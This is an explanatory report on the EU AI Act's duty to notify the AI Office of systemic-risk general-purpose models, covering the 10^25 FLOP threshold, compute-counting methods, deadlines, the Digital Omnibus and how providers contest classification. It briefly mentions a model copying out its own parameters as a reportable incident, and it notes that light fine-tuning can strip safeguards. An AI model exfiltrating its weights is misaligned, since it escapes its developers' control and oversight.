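# First notifications of systemic-risk general-purpose AI models to the EU AI Office, 2025 to 2026

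## The duty to notify and the dates on which it took effect

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has required developers of the largest general-purpose AI models to notify the European Commission. They must do so within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps in a computer), or after they learn that it will. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk, and it imposes extra safety duties on their developers.

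As of December 2026, the duty to notify is well documented, but how companies have met it is mostly confidential. The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office had received information from developers of the most advanced models since 2025 and had held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. This statement comes just after a description of the duty to notify, which implies that notifications have arrived, but it doesn't give their number or dates, or name any companies or models. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission's web page for the article that sets this requirement doesn't link to one.

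In December 2026, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests on 24 August and had asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The Office must therefore have already decided which developers belong in that group. It could have relied on notifications or made its own assessment. Evidence about any particular company has to come from the company's own disclosures, press reports, or an inference from the estimated size of its training runs.

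### What counts as a systemic-risk model

Under the Act, a model is a component of an AI system, as the neural network behind a chatbot is. It becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

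That definition has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, that is about the amount of compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

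The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU, for payment or free of charge, for distribution or use in a commercial activity. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover a Californian or Chinese company that offers a model to European customers.

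Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be tied to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and its effects must be able to spread at scale through the many products built on the model. In an early set of questions and answers, the European Commission accordingly described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The standard therefore changes as the technology advances, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

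The AI Office, which receives the notifications, is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office's staff read the files and talk to the companies, but the Commission legally makes any decision to classify a model or fine its provider.

### How classification, notification and the extra duties connect

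Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk in two cases. The first is when it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is when the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when technical developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

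Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" and include the information needed to show that the condition is met. The provider may argue in the same filing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider has not reported, it may still designate the model.

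The duty to notify applies to models with high-impact capabilities, and compute matters only because models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to have them. Read literally, the duty also covers a developer that matches the best models with less compute. But in the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk, a help desk for companies, the European Commission states that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify or to follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated their model. This makes the duty much easier to apply, since a company can count operations more readily than it can rank its model against every rival's. However, the Commission will learn of a very capable model trained below the threshold only if it finds the model itself.

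Once a model is in the class, Article 55 adds four duties to those that every general-purpose model provider has:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure

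The European Commission interprets the incident-reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including leaks of a model's parameters and cases where the model itself copies them out. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk also lose the usual open-source exemptions from preparing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative.

These duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51, so a provider that notifies the Commission late, or never does, must still meet them. The notification tells the Commission whom to supervise. The scheme is most vulnerable at this point, because the Commission depends on the provider's own count of its compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations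 rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its chapters began to apply at different times. Three later dates matter for notification.

| Date | What changes | Consequence for notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose AI models starts to apply | Providers must notify, but the Commission cannot yet fine them |
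| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers start to apply | The Commission can act against a provider that has not notified |
| 2 August 2027 | Transitional period ends for existing models, those on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Providers of existing models must comply by this date |

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Act's general date of application. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, gives that general date as 2 August 2026. Much of the confusion comes from this second date, because a reader who learns that the Act "applies from August 2026" will easily conclude that notification began then too.

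Providers had a duty to notify even while the Commission could not yet impose fines. When the Commission's powers took effect, the headline of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) announced that the grace period was over. That is a fair description of the period without fines, but it obscures the fact that the duty already applied. The Commission did promise some patience in the first year to companies that had signed its Code of Practice but had not yet carried out every commitment in it. It did not extend that patience to notification, which it listed among the "straightforward" obligations, and it expected providers to send their notifications "without any further delay".

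Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, which matters because much of what it knows comes from the companies. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

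A provider that should have notified in autumn 2025 gained little from the year without fines if it still had not notified when the power to impose them took effect in August 2026, because its breach was continuing. It is harder to say whether a provider could be fined for notifying late but before that date, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

### The legal weight of the Guidelines and the Code of Practice

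The Guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act. They explain when a model counts as general-purpose, who its provider is, what placing on the market means and how to estimate training compute. The Commission published them in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began, after a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May and with input from member states and its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A provider may depart from them but should expect to defend its reading, possibly in court.

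The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments drafted by independent experts with input from companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and a provider that does not sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, so signing the Code does not. The European Parliament's research service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models. The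 Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. The Act does not let providers rely on a code to comply with Article 52, so a signatory must still notify.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed and what it left alone

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation 8 July 2026 and its publication 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. News that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" therefore came shortly before supervision of general-purpose models was due to tighten.

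The delay concerned high-risk AI systems, a separate category that does not depend on training compute. The Omnibus moved the start of the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide that compares the rules before and after each change, records no postponement for general-purpose models and states that their obligations continue to apply.

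The Omnibus did not change the wording of the two-week limit, the 10^25 presumption or the requirement to publish a list. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows the consolidated text as it stood on 27 July 2026 and labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended. Neither Article 52 nor Article 51, which is on a companion page, has such a label. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, also shows Articles 51, 52 and 55 unchanged.

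The Omnibus changed some of the surrounding provisions. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether codes of practice are adequate, with advice from the board of member-state representatives. The AI Office and the board previously shared this task. New Articles 75a to 75d add enforcement powers, including periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The Commission's stated aim in proposing the reform was to centralise oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, although *Digital Omnibus on AI* presents the new powers as powers over model providers. The fine for failing to notify a model is still the one in Article 101.

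## Working out whether a model crosses the threshold

Whether a provider must notify depends on the model's training compute, which only the provider can calculate with any confidence. The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and describes in general terms what to count. An annex to the European Commission's Guidelines provides the method: it lists what belongs in the total, describes two ways of calculating it and sets a standard of accuracy. Providers should make a first estimate before the main training run begins. By then they know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve capacity in advance.

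### What belongs in the total

Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, defines cumulative compute as the compute used for any work meant to make the model more capable before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Pre-training is the long first run in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning is later, usually much smaller training that adapts the model's behaviour. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates.

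The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly changes the model's parameters, the numerical values it learns. The Commission also classifies common cases, but it considers a complete list impossible because training methods change too fast.

| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
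| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
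| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new model (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. In a larger, hypothetical case, a developer uses a model with 200 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). It keeps the best trillion, adds 14 trillion tokens of other text, and trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on the combined 15 trillion. Training the new model takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24, so the total is about 1.03 × 10^25,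 just above the threshold. If the developer counted the compute for generating only the tokens it kept, its total would be about 6.7 × 10^24 and it would conclude that it had nothing to report.

The exemption for public data is harder to defend. The Commission reasons that a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. But read literally, the exemption also covers a developer who publishes their own synthetic dataset, which in the example above would bring the total back down to 6.3 × 10^24.

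Another objection to counting synthetic data at all is practical. Developers rarely put a whole generated dataset into the final training mix, and they may struggle to work out how much compute went into the part they used. Counting discarded samples removes some of that difficulty, because developers don't have to trace which samples they kept. But they still need good records, and the Commission does not explain how to treat a dataset used for several models.

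This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. A company may therefore need two totals for the same model.

The total can also grow after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider later trained it for another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider could argue that the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 exclude the later training. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

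Providers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should also document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. The margin makes no difference for most models, but it matters close to the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have met the standard. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission asks providers in the lower part of that range to watch their actual and expected compute closely, but not to notify as a precaution. A provider there would be wise to recalculate several times during training.

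### Calculating from the model's design

The first method works from the architecture of the model. For many language models, the European Commission accepts a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Generating text requires only the first two, so the synthetic data in the example above took relatively little compute per token.

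Two models from 2024 are useful examples, although much stronger ones have since replaced them, because their developers disclosed both inputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold, and no permissible error could bring it below.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts: the developer divides much of the network into blocks, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

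6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore comes out at about a third of the threshold, but only if P means active parameters. The European Commission defines P as the *total* number of parameters and offers the formula for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much and well above the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the formula is a shortcut for a more general calculation, also in the annex, that multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. Blocks that a token never reaches perform no operations on it.

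Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even among dense models. In the Commission's worked examples, the total for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The total for a model more than six times as large, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The shortcut also leaves out the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. According to a footnote in the annex, this computation is negligible if a model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 128,000 tokens, that is only about 11,000 parameters, which every modern language model far exceeds. The drafters probably meant to compare the input with the width of the model's layers. A developer that trains heavily on very long documents should do the full calculation.

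### Calculating from chips and time

The second method ignores the design of the model and looks at the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieves. Chips never reach their peak for long because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

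The European Commission uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. A cluster of 16,384 such chips at 40% utilisation therefore performs

16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and passes 10^25 FLOP after about 1.54 million seconds, or 18 days. At the same rate it would take about 68 days to match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Put another way, the threshold corresponds to about seven million hours of work by a single H100.

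The estimate depends heavily on utilisation (U). At 50%, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the same cluster reaches the threshold in 14 days, and at 30% it takes 24. A developer that plans for 40% and achieves 50% will underestimate its compute by a fifth, which is within the permitted margin but uses up most of it.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses more than one type of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. It must count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a provider that trains in 8-bit precision but enters the 16-bit peak can end up with about half the true figure.

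The hardware method suits stages of training for which the developer has good machine logs but no simple formula. It can overestimate compute because developers often repeat intermediate calculations to save memory. The Commission lets them leave those repeated operations out of the count, but a measurement taken from the chips will include them. A provider near the threshold has good reason to use both methods and investigate any large difference between the results.

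### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data instead of pre-training one. The AI Act does not specify when this makes them providers. In its Guidelines, the European Commission considers them providers only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats further training that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

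Suppose a bank fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 100 billion tokens of financial text. This takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the short formula. One third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bank has used less than 2% of the amount that would make it a provider. To reach that amount, it would have to train the model on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, which is the scale of pre-training.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. With the first value, the bank would become a provider after about 1.4 trillion tokens. Using this substitute makes the test stricter for anyone who modifies a very large model, which is a good reason to ask the original provider for the actual figure.

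A company that passes the one-third mark when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of another systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and meet the safety and security duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only need to cover the modification. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of so much additional training.

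The result is different if the original model is below the threshold. A third of DeepSeek-V3's compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that added 2 × 10^24 would become the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If it added 7 × 10^24, the combined total would be 1.03 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any parameters a developer starts from, so this company would apparently have to notify even though neither stage of training crossed the threshold by itself.

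Few downstream companies are likely to become providers of systemic-risk models by modifying existing ones. Commenting on the consultation draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to have this effect. The final Guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, says the high bar should reassure businesses that build existing models into their products with minimal changes.

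The rule is weak because compute is a poor measure of what training changed in a model. A developer can remove many of a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and this may raise the risk more than training on a trillion tokens of legal documents would. The one-third mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a developer as a provider. But the Commission's FAQ presents the rule more categorically, as the specific circumstance in which modifiers become providers, and most companies will probably rely on that version. It is also unclear who is modifying the model when a company fine-tunes it through a provider's online interface. The Guidelines suggest that this may depend on who controls the model's parameters.

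### Where the count becomes uncertain

The short formula undercounts the operations used in reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train models that reason. The model attempts a problem many times, either a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. The formula includes the operations for the adjustment but not those for generating the attempts. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for more than three quarters of all operations.

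The annex does not explicitly mention these attempts. The European Commission would presumably count them, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble non-public synthetic data, for which even discarded samples count. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model but does not address the compute for running one to score billions of attempts. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, these uncertainties would matter only after much more training. Generating attempts and training on all of them takes about eight operations per active parameter per token, so the model would need roughly 23 trillion tokens of attempts to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is more text than it was pre-trained on.

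When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the Guidelines explicitly exclude the larger model's training compute from the small model's total. A developer can spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model, train a small one on its outputs, and count only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any non-public data. The small model may therefore stay below the threshold while performing much better than other models of its size. Without the exclusion, every small model distilled from a large one would have the large model's compute added to its total, but the exclusion also means that compute no longer tracks capability where developers rely on distillation. It is also unclear whether a distilled model is always a separate model, because the Guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

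Outsiders have the most trouble estimating training compute because many developers disclose neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data. Outsiders have to guess both, and the errors multiply. If each guess is 30% too low, the estimate will be about half the true figure. Providers face a milder form of the problem when they build on another company's model, because they must include that model's training compute and may not know it. They are allowed to approximate it but should explain how.

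In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared hardware-based estimates of training compute with estimates based on parameters. They identified complex architectures as a particular difficulty and called for standardised methods. Until such methods exist, two competent providers could reach different totals for the same training run, and near the threshold only one of them might notify the AI Office.

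### The dispute over the 10^25 figure

The threshold dates from 2023. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, a training run of that size then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. The Commission can change the figure or add thresholds through a delegated act, which it adopts without reopening the whole law.

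Governments began pressing for a change to the threshold before the duty to notify applied. In January 2025, Bertuzzi and Comte reported for the news service MLex that France wanted new thresholds and criteria in place by 2 August (*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). The Commission missed that date. By late July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

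One argument for raising the threshold is the number of filings it will otherwise produce. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. The provider has to prepare a filing for each model, and the AI Office has to read it. Another argument is that the legal standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold will catch more and more models that do not meet that standard. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, still qualifies for the presumption by compute alone in December 2026, although it is nowhere near the frontier.

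A model does not become less dangerous because a better one has come out. If it could help someone develop a biological weapon in 2025, it can still do so now. The Commission's questions and answers mention "potential societal adaptation" as one reason the class of systemic-risk models may change, which suggests that models should leave the class once society has learned to cope with their capabilities. The growing number of models above the threshold is not evidence that society has learned to do so.

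Those who would keep the present approach can cite *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, can be quantified early in development and can be verified by outsiders. This reasoning would support a threshold of 10^26 as well as 10^25. The argument for the lower figure is that, as algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore already lets more capable models through each year, and a higher one would let through more still. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* identified efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine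 compute thresholds.

The Act requires the Commission to consider both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, but better algorithms also let more exceptional models stay below it, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

This is why some want capability tests as well. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the Act's "unidimensional" thresholds as a shift away from technologically neutral regulation. The Joint Research Centre worked with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six of their studies in October 2025. The European Commission lists studies on compute, identifying high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. In another, the experts proposed judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would address the main weakness of the one-third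 rule. In the compute study, Erben and colleagues proposed adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessments by regulators and expert groups.

Tests measure the abilities that matter under the Act more directly than compute does, but a provider cannot test a model before training it. Tests are therefore a poor trigger for notification, which is due within two weeks of the provider learning that the model will cross the threshold and so may fall due before training starts. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and running them properly is expensive for small companies. It is sensible to keep compute as the first filter, then use tests to exempt large models with modest abilities and include small ones with exceptional abilities. The Act already provides for this in outline, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below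 the threshold. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

In February, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal Commission document that gave low priority to that second correction, refining the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The review of the compute threshold was a separate item. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same MLex report, listed the review among the priorities and cautioned that "de-prioritised" might not mean postponed beyond 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold before refining the criteria, models between the old and new figures would lose the automatic presumption, and the Commission would have to identify the dangerous ones case by case, using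 the general criteria already in the Act.

As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has described it as "currently under review" on an undated web page. But in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and no delegated act appears to have followed.

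## When to notify, what to submit and how to contest the classification

A provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission once its compute estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the period can start on the day the model meets the condition or on the day it "becomes known that it will be met". For a large planned run, the provider knows this before the model meets the condition, often before training has begun. The provider must notify "without delay", so if its figures are ready on the second day, it should not wait until the fourteenth.

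### When the two weeks begin

According to recital 112, a developer reserves computing capacity in advance, so it can know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission therefore concludes in its Guidelines that the two-week notification period starts with the first estimate, made before the large pre-training run, if that estimate is above the threshold.

Suppose a company approves a training plan on Monday 11 January 2027. It has reserved 16,384 H100 chips for 60 days from 1 March and expects 40% utilisation, which gives about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The company now knows that the model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so its notification is due by 25 January, five weeks before training starts. The run will cross the threshold on about 18 March and end on 29 April.

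If the company had planned a run of only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decided on 6 April to extend it to 1.2 × 10^25, the two weeks would start with that decision, and the notification would be due by 20 April.

With real plans, it may be hard to say when a company "knew". The Act's wording requires knowledge that the model *will* meet the condition. The Commission's Guidelines set a lower bar, under which a notification may be due once the provider can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. A plan that still depends on a funding round might meet the Guidelines' test but not the Act's. A provider can avoid this argument by dating its estimate and counting the notification period from that date. The Commission does not explain how to withdraw a notification if the company later abandons the run.

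### What the notification contains and how to send it

The notification can be short. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The company in the example would report 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its assumptions about chips, time and utilisation. The estimate is less precise than two significant figures imply, since the permitted 30% margin runs from 2.4 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not list parameter counts, benchmark results or risk assessments, although a provider that contests the classification will need some of them.

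The Commission also does not ask for a corrected figure when training ends. It can still obtain one, because providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. That documentation covers computational resources, as the Commission notes in its FAQ on the Guidelines.

The way to submit a notification has changed since the duty began. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's web page from August 2025, tells providers to contact a dedicated AI Office mailbox and mentions practical guidance for the notification. The later version, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says they "must use" EU SEND, a platform for sending documents securely. An authorised representative can file on the provider's behalf. The platform also accepts requests for reassessment,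 serious-incident reports and the documents due under the Code of Practice.

In its overview of the obligations, the European Commission still tells providers that need to notify a model to contact the mailbox, and it offers the practical guidance there. But the mailbox is better for questions, because EU SEND is compulsory and a provider that only sends an email risks missing the deadline.

### Later versions of the same model

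Developers release new versions of their models every few months and have to work out which ones need a notification. The same rule applies as for counting compute, so everything the provider does after the large pre-training run starts belongs to the same model. The European Commission confirms in its Service Desk FAQ that this holds even if the provider markets the result under a new name.

One notification therefore covers a pre-training run and everything the provider builds on it. If the company in the example releases its model as Version 4, adds months of reinforcement learning and sells it as Version 5, it does not have to notify again. Outsiders cannot count notifiable models by product name, and the Commission accepts that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

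This rule is easy to apply, but it means that Article 52 does not require a new notification even if version 5 is far more capable than the model the company originally notified. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to update their risk report before releasing a change that materially undermines their earlier assessment. The Commission presents the rule as its approach "for now" because it finds it hard to define a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes. The least certain case is a second large pre-training run that starts from the first model's parameters. It could count as further development of the old model or as a new one, and a cautious provider would notify again.

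### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

Under Article 52(2), a provider that contests the presumption must send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification and base them on the model's specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or concede the capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk. The European Commission has rejected the most obvious form of the second argument, that the provider's safeguards keep the risk under control. In its view, safeguards manage a risk that the model still poses, so they help the provider meet its duty to mitigate risks but do not change the model's classification. The provider would have to show that the model poses no systemic risk even without safeguards. The Commission gives no example of such a model, and it is hard to think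 of one that is as capable as the best in the world. Most contests will therefore probably be about capabilities.

For those, the Commission wants benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capabilities:

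- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, and the tools the model is expected to use
- the context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once

It will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A plausible candidate for a successful challenge would be a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, largely on smaller European languages, whose forecast scores in coding and science are well below those of the leading models. The company in the example, at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would find it harder to contest the classification successfully.

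The standard is demanding because, according to the Guidelines, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word does not appear in Article 52, and it suggests that the provider will lose a close case. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, but it has not said how many models belong to that group or how far behind them a model must be. Notifying early weakens the provider's case, because a model due out in several months is compared with today's best models instead of the better ones that will exist by then. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information the provider submits after the notification.

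The Commission decides whether to accept the arguments, and it must give reasons either way. Before rejecting them, it has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps. The EU adopted procedural rules in 2026, but they do not appear to set one either. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes them as covering model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine.

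The lack of a deadline for the Commission's answer matters because contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. The extra duties apply from the time the model meets the condition and, if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, end on the day it informs the provider. A provider that waits seven months for a favourable answer must therefore comply in the meantime, and may by then have done most of the work it hoped to avoid.

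The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter foresaw this problem in July 2025. Their statement, which precedes the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. If many of those models are well behind the frontier, the Commission could face a long queue of reasonable objections.

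A provider that successfully contests its model's classification must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

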